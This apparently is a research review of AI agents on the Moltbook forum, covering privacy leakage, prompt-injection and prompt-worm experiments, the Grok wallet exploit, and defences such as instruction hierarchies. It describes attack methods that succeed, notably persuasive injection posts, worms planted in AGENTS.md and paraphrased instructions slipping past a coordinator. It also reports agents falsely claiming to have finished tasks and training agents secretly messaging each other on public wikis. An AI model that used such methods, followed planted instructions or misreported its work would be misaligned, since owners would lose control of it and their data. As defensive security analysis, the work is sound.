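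Conversations between a user and an assistant provide better evidence of cause and effect. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 play 300 users, each of whom talked repeatedly with an assistant that remembered earlier sessions. When the researchers removed the assistant's references to a user's personal details, the users stated 37 new facts per 1,000 possible ones between sessions 41 and 50, compared with 58 when the references remained. But the assistant was referring to the user's own life, which may prompt a reply more strongly than a stranger's disclosure about somebody else.

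Researchers have also tried to isolate how much agents influence each other on another social network. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents formed ties with others whose writing was similarly gendered. Their influence on each other's writing was modest, and near zero early on.

### Planting the example

Priyanshu and colleagues also ran a controlled test in which they chose what the agents read. They froze the forum after the free run and placed one new agent at a time in a copy of it. No other agents were active, and the new agent's posts did not change the forum.

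The researchers then planted posts in which invented agents casually shared details about their users. They gave each one 1.2 times as many upvotes as the board's previous top post, so that agents browsing by popularity would see it. There were five levels:

| Level | Boards with planted oversharing |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | The busiest board |
| 3 | The three busiest |
| 4 | The five busiest |
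| 5 | All 124 |

The researchers tested seven models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and previews of Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro. They ran each model with ten user profiles and five limits on run length, from 10 to 50 tool calls. They also switched two settings on and off: an instruction to protect private information, and a set of suggested boards matching the user's interests. There were 1,000 runs per model and 7,000 in total.

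A steady rise in leakage from level 1 to level 5 would be good evidence that examples cause disclosure, but the paper's text does not give results by level. It reports that most models leaked more in longer runs, with several approaching or exceeding 50–60% at 50 tool calls. A longer run exposes an agent to more of other agents' disclosures, but the agent's own earlier messages also stay in its context, so it may be following its own example. Even level 1 included oversharing, because the frozen forum already contained the leaks from the free run.

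The paper mainly compares a leakage rate of 45.3% for OpenAI's models on the forum with 19.95% in isolation. The 19.95% comes from *CIMemories*, in which Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) gave models a user's personal details and had them write messages to people such as a landlord or a doctor. It is the average of their results for GPT-5 (25.08%) and GPT-4o (14.82%). They also tested a third OpenAI model, o3, and including its 38.51% would raise the average to 26.1%.

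The two rates also measure different things. Mireshghallah and colleagues counted the share of a user's private facts that a model revealed at least once in an unsuitable message, over five attempts at each task. Priyanshu and colleagues looked for leaks in each message an agent wrote. The studies also used different judges, with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge in *CIMemories*. Comparing the rates therefore doesn't show that a social setting doubles leakage. Priyanshu and colleagues also don't explain why the rate in their controlled test was about twenty times that of the free run, which used the same forum and three of the same models.

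### Telling agents to keep quiet

The privacy instruction helped one model far more than the others. The paper gives these totals of leaking messages for three of the seven:

| Model | Without the instruction | With it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,296 | 482 | 79% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,889 | 2,194 | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 2,624 | 2,102 | 20% |

Each total covers 500 runs, so GPT-5's average fell from between four and five leaking messages per run to about one. In the worst example, an agent that had the instruction still revealed private details in 27 of its 29 messages. The totals don't show how many messages each model wrote, so part of any reduction could come from agents posting less.

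Newer models have since replaced all seven, and these figures are weak evidence of how their successors would behave. The difference between GPT-5 and GPT-4o fits the Nevan test, in which GPT-4o revealed its secret code and GPT-5 did not.

Priyanshu and colleagues conclude that many agents "go native", meaning that the forum's habits override their instructions. The totals alone can't establish this, because a model that followed the instruction poorly whatever it read could produce the same numbers. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing the instruction's effect on agents in a forum full of disclosures with its effect on agents in a forum that had none.

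### Agents that have to cooperate

Most forum posts do not require an agent to mention its owner. Wang and Jiang (April 2026) studied the harder case of agents that need to share something to complete a task. Their test, AgentSocialBench, has 352 invented scenarios. In one, the agents of a woman having chemotherapy help plan a group hike and have to arrange an easy route without revealing why she needs it. Eight models ran the agents, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether they revealed each private fact fully, partly or not at all.

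Wang and Jiang compared three levels of privacy instruction. The table gives the average leakage rate for each, counting both partial and full leaks.

| Instruction | Two-party scenarios | Group scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy guidance | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Rules and approved vague wording | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| The same, with templates and a checklist | 0.32 | 0.13 |

Under the strictest instructions, agents at least partly withheld 77–93% of the facts they had fully revealed without guidance. But they also began to hint at 10–20% of the facts they had previously left out. An agent that would have said nothing about its user's diet might now mention "some health considerations". Wang and Jiang call this the abstraction paradox, because teaching agents a discreet way to discuss a secret can lead them to bring it up.

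The increase in the group scenarios is small, and conflicting descriptions of the judge make it harder to interpret. Wang and Jiang write in one place that the judge used each scenario's list of acceptable phrases, and in another that it never saw the list. If it did not see the list, it could have counted an approved phrase as a partial leak. The baseline prompt, which had no privacy guidance, also told agents to share whatever was "relevant and useful", so it was not neutral.

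AgentSocialBench suggests that adding participants doesn't necessarily make each agent disclose more, though it does not test whether agents copy each other's disclosures. Wang and Jiang found that group chats leaked about as much as conversations in which an agent mediated between two people, and that agents competing with each other revealed much less. But the lower averages for groups don't prove that groups are safer, because some of the group measures count each recipient separately.

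More participants can make a leak worse. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) found leaks in 60.6% to 62.8% of scenarios, regardless of how the agents were connected. The share of scenarios in which a secret reached an agent added in the larger networks varied more, from about 34% to 52%.

Drawing attention to a secret can also backfire in other settings. In *PrivacyPeek* (2026), an explicit privacy marker raised leakage by at least 3% on five agents and lowered it by that much on only three. Wang and Jiang suggest telling agents to avoid a sensitive topic when silence would be natural, as it usually is on a forum, though they did not test this. Kaneko and colleagues tested a similar instruction, telling their assistant not to state or presuppose personal details about the user. Leakage fell to about the level of an assistant without access to its memory, and the assistant's answers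 kept most of the improvement that came from memory.

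## Whether agents act on what they read

Some agents act on what they read on Moltbook. Zenity Labs published harmless test posts that linked to a web page, and in less than a week the page received visits from more than 1,000 internet addresses. But opening a link is a minor action, and no published source documents an owner who lost money, data or control of a computer because an agent obeyed a Moltbook post.

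### Exposure, reply, action and harm

Reports about hostile posts often treat four different events as one. Suppose a post tells agents to install a skill that steals passwords:

| Event | What happens | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The agent's program downloads the post into the model's context | Moltbook or the owner, from their logs |
| Reply | The agent comments on the post | Anyone who reads the thread |
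| Action | The agent installs the skill because of the post | The owner, from records on the computer |
| Harm | The skill sends a password to a thief | The owner, perhaps weeks later |

An agent's claim that it has done something is poor evidence that it did. An agent can write that it has installed the skill when it hasn't, or install it without commenting. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, had 16 models carry out tasks in nine simulated apps. In 27.4% of ordinary runs, the agent reported success on an unfinished task or claimed an action it hadn't taken. The share rose to 61.4% when the researchers added four kinds of trouble, including injected text and failed tool calls.

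Lia and Dipta also measured exposure and action separately. Injected text reached the agent in 53.4% of runs, and the agent followed it in 20.4% of those, or about 11% of all runs. Plausible requests from another person were more effective, at 47.6%. In one example, the user has chosen a new password and a contact emails to suggest a different one. Such requests have no trick wording for a model to recognise.

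Malicious messages can also harm an agent's owner when the agent never obeys them. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a challenge in which strangers emailed the author's OpenClaw agent to try to make it reveal a file of secrets. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and the agent never leaked the secrets. But processing the emails cost Irarrázaval more than $500, and Google suspended the agent's email account for three days. The agent ran Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had trained to resist injection, and Irarrázaval suspects that weaker models would have done worse. He had also told the agent not to reply to emails, and after about 500 emails it wrote in its memory that they were probably part of a security exercise.

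Most research on Moltbook covers only exposure and replies, because those are what outsiders can see. 10a Labs states in *When Agents Talk* that it did not try to measure whether hostile posts compromised agents or changed their behaviour.

Showing that an agent acted *because* of a post requires a comparison with the same agent in the same situation without the post. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, made this kind of comparison for agent failures in the news, such as a coding agent that deleted a company's database. They rebuilt each incident twice, once with the suspected cause and once without it, and defined the effect of the cause as

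P(harm with the cause) − P(harm without the cause).

Agents running on five current models made the reported mistake in 18–33% of runs when the cause was present and in at most 1% when it was absent. Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for agents on the live forum.

### Zenity Labs' test

Zenity Labs came closest to measuring whether agents on Moltbook itself act on what they read. Its researchers, named in The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents* as Stav Cohen and Joao Donato, wanted to find out how many agents were active and whether posts could direct them. They posted links to their own web page, which recorded each visitor's IP address.

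The first post was handwritten and resembled a prompt injection. It received five upvotes, several comments and a few visits to the page. A modified version received no upvotes or comments. The difference might have been due to the wording or the timing, since spam on the main board pushed new posts out of view within minutes.

To remove the effect of timing, the researchers ran laboratory tests. They saved copies of Moltbook's list of new posts on their own server, replaced one post with a test post, and had their own agents read this list instead of the real one. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, which the researchers chose because they seemed popular with OpenClaw users. Each test recorded whether the agents ignored the post, upvoted it, commented on it or followed its link.

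The agents mostly ignored simple injections, and they skipped or downvoted posts that looked like spam. They responded more to posts that told a story, ended with a question or discussed how agents work. Ye and colleagues also found that standard injected commands rarely succeeded in their tests.

Zenity Labs gives no success rates, number of runs or separate results for each model, so the size of the advantage is unknown. It also mainly describes the better posts as drawing attention and interaction. A story may draw more comments than a crude command without making agents any more likely to follow the instructions in it.

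The researchers then posted in the more successful style on the live forum, using several accounts that upvoted each other's posts. In less than a week, their page received over 1,600 visits from more than 1,000 addresses in over 70 countries, 468 of them in the United States.

Zenity Labs limited the test to a harmless link and did not ask agents to run commands, reveal secrets or spend money. But the linked page logged the addresses of strangers' agents, and the team published a world map based on them. In its account, the team does not mention asking the agents' owners for consent.

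### What a visit proves

The number of internet addresses can differ from the number of agents, because several agents on one home network can share an address and one agent can appear under several if its connection changes. Search engine crawlers and people reading Moltbook could also have opened the link. Zenity Labs says that it recorded only agents but does not explain how it excluded other visitors. It reports more than 1,000 agents in its summary but "hundreds" in its conclusion.

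Even an exact count of the agents that visited the link would not give a success rate, because nobody knows how many agents read the posts. If 1,000 agents visited, the rate would be 50% if 2,000 had seen the link but only 2% if 50,000 had.

A visit is also weak evidence that the agent acted on its own. An agent might open the link during a scheduled heartbeat, or its owner might have told it a minute earlier to look for interesting projects.

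It is even harder to conclude that a visiting agent was obeying an instruction. Someone who sends an agent to a discussion forum probably expects it to open links, so the visit may be ordinary browsing that the owner wanted. Zenity Labs nevertheless describes the visitors as agents it had manipulated, and The Decoder reported in its headline that researchers "hijacked" the network.

*LivePI* (2026) uses a stricter standard, counting an attack as successful only if the injected text changed what the agent did and the attacker's harmful goal was met. Zenity Labs' visits would not count because the researchers deliberately had no harmful goal. *LivePI* tests OpenClaw on a real server with a live browser, test accounts for email and chat, and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance.

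The visits show that a stranger's post can lead agents to contact an outside server. This reveals an address to the server's operator and brings a page that Moltbook's moderators don't control into the agent's context. Zenity Labs argues that an attacker could have used the same route for much worse instructions. That would have exposed agents to the instructions, but the test did not measure how many would have obeyed, and a model that opens a link may still refuse to transfer money.

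### How agents replied to attack posts

Zhang, Mei and colleagues instead looked at replies to posts they classed as attacks. Of these replies, 4.9% complied, 7.5% warned others or reported the post, and 17.0% discussed its ideas as philosophy. If these groups do not overlap, the remaining 70.6% did none of these.

The 4.9% is based on what agents wrote, so it does not measure the share that obeyed. Most agents that read a post leave no comment, and one that silently ran a command would not be counted.

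The paper doesn't explain how the researchers sorted the replies. Much of their other analysis relies on keywords, which they acknowledge can count too many or too few cases. A keyword search could easily count a joke like "Sure, and I'll send you my owner's house keys too" or a warning like "I ran this in a test environment and it steals passwords" as compliance. A search for philosophical words would classify the refusal "I have thought about freedom, and I choose to keep my rules" as a discussion.

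It isn't clear what compliance would mean for some of the attack posts. An approving comment on a manifesto such as "Awakening Code" may only express agreement with an opinion. CircuitDreamer's post about the flaw in Moltbook's voting system had 9,941 comments, and an agent that tested and confirmed the flaw might have been helping to get it fixed.

A few accounts could also have affected the percentages. The most repeated comment in the collection, a contemplative text associated with the account botcrong, appeared 10,637 times, and each copy under an attack post could have been counted as philosophical discussion. The accounts behind three of the four highest-scoring manifestos (EnronEnjoyer, SlimeZone and MilkMan) wrote 65,127 comments, or 19% of the total. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found that 8.0% of all replies were agents replying to their own content, so some of the "responses to attacks"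 may have come from the attackers.

Many replies also seem to be missing. Ordinary posts averaged 3.8 comments and attack posts averaged 8.0, which implies at least 520,000 comments on the 137,485 posts, but the collection contains only 345,580. If the missing third came mostly from the longest threads, where many of the attack posts were, the true mix of replies could be quite different from the mix in the collection.

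### The claim of six times the engagement

Zhang, Mei and colleagues also conclude that Moltbook rewards attacks, because attack posts had a mean score of 309.3, compared with 51.3 for normal posts. The difference in comments was much smaller, with attack posts receiving about twice as many.

The scores are doubtful, given the flaw in the voting system. The top four manifestos scored between 585,886 and 730,718 points. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 1.3 million posts from a longer period that included the same days, and found a maximum of 7,858 upvotes and a median of zero. Moltbook may have corrected the scores or removed the posts before the researchers collected their data.

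Two inflated posts could account for the whole difference between the attack and normal averages. The paper's averages for other groups of posts imply that the collection had about 8.5 million points in total. For both averages to fit that total, there must have been about 5,600 attack posts with 1.74 million points between them. The four manifestos had 2.77 million points, so the attack average can include at most two of them, although the paper describes all four as social engineering. If it includes the two highest, the other attack posts averaged about 49 points, slightly less than normal posts.

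Even accurate vote counts would be a poor measure of persuasion. De Marzo and colleagues found that only 0.31% of 13.5 million votes were downvotes, so agents rarely use votes to show disapproval. Votes are also easy to inflate. On one of Zenity Labs' test posts, 14 of the 35 upvotes came from the researchers' own accounts.

A post with thousands of comments may have had far fewer readers. Zenity Labs found that some posts stayed at the top of the "Hot" list for more than 17 days, where agents encountered them repeatedly. An agent can add a new comment each time, but a second upvote cancels its first. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) bases its engagement figures on comments alone and cautions that one person may control several accounts.

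The subject of a post could also explain its popularity. 10a Labs found that discussions of philosophy and identity drew unusually high average engagement compared with larger technical communities, and manifestos about freedom share these subjects. To test whether hostile content attracts agents, researchers would need to compare the manifestos with harmless posts on the same themes and exclude any post with manipulated votes.

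### Cases of real loss

Several accounts suggest that Moltbook posts have already caused harm, but none identifies a victim. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Autonomous AI Agents on Moltbook Cause Security and Social Harms* (2026), refers to financial scams and unauthorised control of devices, but its AI-generated summary doesn't name an owner or give an amount lost. Tran (2026), in *Lessons from Moltbook*, argues that the risk of injection is not hypothetical and cites the 506 injections that Riegler and Gautam counted in the forum's first days, but these were attempts. Zenity Labs found cryptocurrency-theft posts but says their impact or success remained unverified.

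*Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw*, by the security company Irregular, describes how a loss could happen if an agent copied a hostile post into HEARTBEAT.md. The software would then treat the text as a standing instruction from the owner. Irregular presents this as a possibility and reports no actual case. The documented security failures, such as the fake skills on ClawHub and Moltbook's open database, had other causes.

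The closest documented case happened on X on May 4, 2026. Grok, xAI's chatbot, had a cryptocurrency wallet that a separate trading agent called Bankrbot could operate. An attacker got Grok to write a public reply containing a payment instruction, and Bankrbot carried it out, sending the attacker 3 billion DRB tokens. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* values the tokens at $155,000 to $200,000. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* describes most of these steps as reported or alleged. The attacker's original message has since disappeared, but the transfer is recorded on a public blockchain.

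Grok only wrote a reply, but Bankrbot turned it into a financial transaction because it accepted Grok's public posts as orders from the wallet's owner. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, an earlier version of Bankrbot had ignored Grok's replies to prevent this, but its developers left the safeguard out when they rewrote the software. The attacker returned about 80% of the funds. Bankr, the company behind the agent, said it would discuss the rest with the token's community. A group named the DRB Task Force called the transfer theft.

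The Grok case shows that a message on a social network can lead one agent to make another lose real money. But it differs from the usual danger on Moltbook because the attacker addressed Grok directly instead of waiting for an agent to find a post.

The cause is less clear in another case on X, from February 2026. A user told an agent called Lobstar Wilde that he needed money for his uncle's medical treatment, and the agent sent him all its LOBSTAR tokens, worth about $250,000 according to ForkLog. In *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, Sikder (2026) attributes the size of the transfer to a technical error that multiplied the intended amount by 1,000. If so, the agent meant to send only about $250 in response to the appeal, and the error caused the rest of the loss.

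Attackers also seem to cause only a minority of the harm that agents do. Wang and colleagues studied 72 incidents with real-world harm and found no attacker in 62 of them. The agents had been doing their assigned tasks and missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test that used a company's live database. When the researchers rebuilt known injection exploits against commercial products, current models caused harm in 2 of 180 sessions. The 72 incidents come from public reports, however, so they would not include a theft that nobody noticed.

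A theft that began with a Moltbook post could be especially hard to notice. OpenClaw hides heartbeat messages from the owner by default, and a thief might use a stolen key weeks after the post disappeared. To trace the loss, the owner would need a record of what the agent read and did, but Moltbook's public archives contain only what agents posted.

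## Instructions that pass from agent to agent

A hostile instruction can outlast the post that carried it if the agents that obey it also repeat it. In laboratory tests on OpenClaw, agents that received one such instruction in another agent's message repeated it in 63% of trials. Nobody has confirmed a case of this on Moltbook or any other live forum.

For an instruction to spread, an agent has to accept it, keep it, and repeat it where other agents will read it. An agent that repeats the instruction immediately only needs to keep it in its context, while one that saves it in a configuration file can go on repeating it for weeks. The "PINEAPPLE" canary could not have spread this way, because a reply containing that word and a username contains no instruction for the next agent to follow.

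Ars Technica's *The rise of Moltbook suggests viral AI prompts may be the next big security threat* (2026) calls such text a "prompt worm", after the computer worms that copy themselves between machines. It adds that agents might share these prompts without being tricked, because they imitate human conversation. A prompt worm consists only of text, unlike the prototype in Mogensen (2026), *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns as it spreads*, which is malware.

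### When copying grows and when it dies out

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new carriers that each carrier creates:

R = c × p

Here c is the number of agents a carrier exposes before someone removes the instruction, and p is the chance that an exposed agent accepts the instruction and repeats it where others will read it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 agents read each carrier's copy. If one reader in ten accepts and repeats it, R is 20 × 0.10 = 2. One carrier creates two more, those create four, and the tenth round adds 1,024. If one reader in fifty does, R is 20 × 0.02 = 0.4. A hundred carriers then create 40 new ones, those create 16, and the total levels off at about 167.

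An instruction can therefore still spread when R is below 1, but only to a limited extent. Even when R is above 1, it may die out early if the first few carriers happen to reach only agents that refuse. Growth slows once many readers already carry the instruction.

An average contact rate can understate how easily an instruction spreads when a few members of a network have far more contacts than the rest. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a classic model by Kephart and White, in which a computer virus persists only if contact is frequent enough relative to the rate of cure. That threshold falls towards zero in networks with a few very well-connected members. Activity on Moltbook is similarly uneven, so one popular account that repeated an instruction could do more to spread it than thousands of quiet ones.

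Two kinds of agent can also sustain a spread together that neither would sustain alone. If each carrier creates 0.6 new carriers of its own kind and 0.5 of the other, the spread would die out in either kind alone because each carrier would create fewer than one new carrier. Together, each carrier creates 1.1, so the spread continues. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, works through a more detailed example, also with made-up figures, in which the rate is 1.092. In that example, controls on outside contact and on what agents save reduce the rate to 0.381.

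### AgentWorm

Two laboratory projects from 2024 showed that prompts can copy themselves. Morris II spread through applications such as email assistants, and Prompt Infection spread through direct messages between agents in one system, according to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026). In March 2024, Security Boulevard's *Self-Replicating AI Malware is Here* noted that nobody had yet seen such a worm outside a laboratory.

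In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on unmodified OpenClaw software. They ran several agents on an isolated computer, with no shared files and only a simulated chat channel between them. A script infected the first agent, which then tried to get a second agent to add the instruction to its AGENTS.md file. The first agent had up to three attempts, each lasting up to eight turns of conversation.

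A trial counted as a success only if the second agent saved the instruction, carried out a test action after a restart, and repeated the instruction in reply to an ordinary message. The team ran 50 trials for each combination of three routes, three test actions, and five models, for a total of 2,250.

| Model | Success on first attempt | Success within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% |
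| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% |
| Average | 46% | 63% |

Success depended more on the route than on the test action. Attacks through skills succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for links to a web page. However, the researchers list pre-installed skill packages among the scripted parts of the test, so the 82% may not account for whether an agent would choose to install a stranger's skill.

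In 90 further trials, the saved instruction survived five restarts every time, and no agent removed it. The team also tested how far agents would pass the instruction along chains of up to five agents. Chains averaged 4.8 steps for skills, 4.1 for links, and 3.0 for direct messages. Skills and links deliver the same file each time, but a model had to write out each direct message again, and the wording gradually weakened from an order to a suggestion. These follow-up tests apparently used Minimax-M2.5, the most compliant of the five models.

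An adapted version succeeded in 57% of 60 trials on Hermes Agent, a separate agent framework that scans skills before installing them, so the weakness is not limited to OpenClaw.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues estimate a reproduction number of 4.2 for agents running Minimax-M2.5 by multiplying its success rate of 0.84 by five contacts. They measured the success rate in their tests but assumed the number of contacts. The 0.84 is also slightly too low for this purpose, because an agent can spread the instruction without carrying out the test action. Across the five models, agents repeated the instruction in 73% of trials, while all three steps succeeded in 63%.

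The researchers' estimate covers one round of contact, but an agent that stays infected can infect others in every round. In their simulation of 40,000 agents with five contacts each per round, 95–97% ended up infected when owners cleaned 5% of infected agents per round. When each agent had one contact per round and owners cleaned half of the infected agents, the infection died out. The researchers expect it to spread more slowly in live use than in their tests, because busy channels would dilute the message, people might notice it, and some owners change the default settings.

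### Which defences broke the cycle

Written rules reduced the worm's success rate but did not stop it. The team added three levels of caution to the agents' configuration files and ran 180 trials per level across four of the five models. Without these rules, the success rate was 0.65. General advice to be careful lowered it to 0.55, and a rule to treat outside content as data lowered it to 0.53, a difference small enough to be chance. The strictest level, which also forbade agents to change their own configuration files on instructions from a message, web page or skill, lowered it to 0.37.

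Zhang, Wei and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to agents reading the rule and the injected instruction in the same file and giving them equal weight. This explains an infected agent's continued obedience to the injected instruction better than it explains the first infection, when the file still contained only the owner's text.

Two of OpenClaw's built-in controls gave very different results, although both brought the overall success rate to zero:

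| Control | Saved the instruction | Carried out the test action | Repeated the instruction | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% | 65% |
| Limits on commands | 75% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Isolation from the host's files | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Limiting which commands an agent could run blocked the test action, but agents still saved the instruction with their ordinary file-writing tool and passed it on. An owner who saw no harmful command run could wrongly conclude that the agent was unaffected, while it continued to expose other agents with weaker settings to the instruction.

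Isolation worked because the agent's tools ran in a sealed environment whose changes disappeared when the session ended, so the real AGENTS.md file never changed, however persuasive the message was. None of the 82 readable OpenClaw settings files the team found on GitHub had this isolation switched on, though people who publish their settings may not be typical owners.

Isolation from files would not stop an instruction that an agent repeats immediately. OpenAI disclosed examples of such instructions on September 25, 2026. In the simplest example, an assistant replied to a hostile email and quoted all of it, which passed the instruction to the next reader. A version of GPT-Red, OpenAI's model for automatically finding attacks, found this example. *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (CBINEWS, 2026), a Chinese news report, identifies the vulnerable models as GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating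 Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tool calls.

### A leak through a team of agents

An instruction can also pass through several agents without copying itself. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a team of agents for an imaginary company. A coordinator divided each request between a database agent and an agent that sent emails. The database agent could read private records only when the user had permission to see them.

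The researchers planted an instruction in the public part of the database. When a user with permission asked a harmless question, such as which department a colleague worked in, the database agent read the planted text, fetched employees' social security numbers and sent the coordinator a request to email them to an outside address. The coordinator passed this request to the email agent. The access control worked as designed, because the user was entitled to see the records.

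The team ran five models 3,000 times each and counted a leak only if the correct numbers reached the attacker's address. GPT-4.1 mini was the most vulnerable, leaking about once in every four to nine questions, depending on the database and the wording of the attack. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked less often, o4-mini leaked once, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. But when the attacker asked for the records to be put in the public database instead of an email, even Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes complied. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

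A resistant coordinator gave little protection to a team with a weak database agent. With Claude Sonnet 4 as coordinator and GPT-4.1 mini in the other roles, the attack needed an average of 6 to 16 questions. With the models swapped, it needed at least 84 and usually failed. Naik and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 mini paraphrased the planted instruction in a way that hid its purpose, so the coordinator never saw the suspicious wording. A filter that looks for known phrases could therefore catch the original post and miss another agent's summary of it. In AgentWorm, by contrast, rewriting weakened the instruction.

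### On a public forum

Agents interact differently on Moltbook than in either lab experiment. An AgentWorm target faced up to 24 turns of persuasion addressed to it personally, while an agent browsing a feed may read a hostile post once and move on. Moltbook's threads are also mostly shallow, which may further limit how far instructions spread. In OMNI-LEAK, all the agents served one company and the coordinator needed the database agent's answer to do its job, whereas an agent on a forum can ignore a stranger's post without failing at a task.

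A forum post, however, can have many more readers than the five contacts that AgentWorm's estimate assumes. If only 2% of readers accepted and repeated an instruction, R would still pass 1 once each copy had more than 50 readers. That many readers per copy would be hard to maintain, because the copies would compete for places in the same feeds, and an agent that read ten of them would count only once. Nobody has measured how many agents read each post on Moltbook or how often they repeat its instructions, so nobody can calculate R there.

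An attacker may not need agents to copy an instruction, because one popular post, or a burst of posts from a single operator, can reach many agents directly. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) report in *ASTELD* that attackers in the ClawHavoc campaign placed malicious skills in OpenClaw's marketplace, and that investigators eventually identified 1,184 of them. They describe a coordinated attack on a shared source rather than agents passing an instruction to one another.

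Repeated text on Moltbook is poor evidence of a prompt worm, especially since one operator can post under many names. To confirm that an instruction spread by itself, researchers would need to show that an agent read it, repeated it as a result, and was not controlled by whoever posted the first copy. Moltbook's public archives can't show what an agent read, so a small outbreak could have gone unnoticed, particularly if agents reworded the instruction as they passed it on.

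Matsuoka's review of evidence up to August 5, 2026, likewise separates controlled worms on real software from uncontrolled spread on the public internet. OpenAI reported in September that it had no sign of self-copying injections in real incidents or anywhere outside its training environments. The closest live case involved cooperation rather than a hostile instruction. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes how agents that OpenAI was training exchanged thousands of messages on public wikis between May and July 2026, and made backup copies when a moderator deleted pages.

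## Defences that help the model resist

Owners can make an agent less likely to follow hostile posts by choosing a model trained to resist them, or by adding written warnings, filters and detectors. The newest models are much harder to mislead than older ones. Added defences often stop known attacks, but an attacker who keeps revising those attacks can get past many of the defences. For example, the filter PIGuard stopped every attack in a standard test, but 28% of them succeeded after an attacker revised them.

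### Fixed and adaptive tests

Many tests of these defences use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated jobs such as paying a bill or sending a message on Slack. Some of the text their tools return contains an injected instruction. Researchers measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's task. They also run the jobs without attacks to see how much a defence interferes with ordinary work.

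AgentDojo's standard attacks are fixed, so a defence can score well just by recognising their text. In an adaptive attack, the attacker tries one version against a particular defence, sees how well it worked, and uses the result to improve the next version against that defence.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, some against injection and others against jailbreaks. The attacks came from automated methods and a competition with more than 500 people. The developers of most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. On a subset of the tests, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors collectively succeeded every time.

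Knowing how a defence works also helps the attacker. One of the 12 defences, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls both times. The automated search succeeded 76% of the time when it had no information about MELON and 95% when it did.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, who in some tests could also see a filter's confidence scores. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a much more limited attacker, a language model that had six rounds to improve each attack and was told only how often earlier versions had succeeded. This is closer to the situation on Moltbook, where someone who asks agents for votes can count the votes.

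### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by their source. Serpa and colleagues describe a ranking that puts the system prompt first, then the user's messages, then text from tools and documents, which would include forum posts. The developer trains the model on conversations in which these sources conflict and rewards it for following the higher-ranking one. This training gives the model only a tendency to follow the ranking, so it can still fail in situations unlike those it was trained on.

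OpenAI measured the effects of such training on GPT-5 Mini. When the system prompt and the user gave conflicting instructions, the model's score rose from 0.84 to 0.95. Its science and mathematics scores hardly changed. On one test of needless refusals, its score rose from 0.79 to 1.00, and on another it fell from 0.91 to 0.90. The clearest decline was in ordinary chat, where its win rate against an older model, o1, fell from 71% to 66%.

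Training on a fixed set of attacks gives much weaker protection. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but Nasr and colleagues raised it to 96%. They point out that in image recognition, training produced real resistance only when the attacks kept improving as the model trained. OpenAI now trains its models against GPT-Red, its automated attacker.

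According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in an internal test, up from 96.23%. OpenAI used GPT-Red for both the training and the test, so the model may do worse against unfamiliar attackers.

The security company Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 attacks from its own 2026 competitions, which covered coding, tool use and computer use. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against Astra with its safeguards on, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks dated from April or earlier and Astra came out in September, so the competitors had not tailored them to it. Gray Swan also has ties to the companies whose models it tests. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), a paper on one of its public injection competitions.

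Anthropic's models have reached lower rates. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in Gray Swan's test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. The test version and safeguards may have differed from those for Astra, so the results do not show which company's model is safer. In September 2026, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an external injection benchmark.

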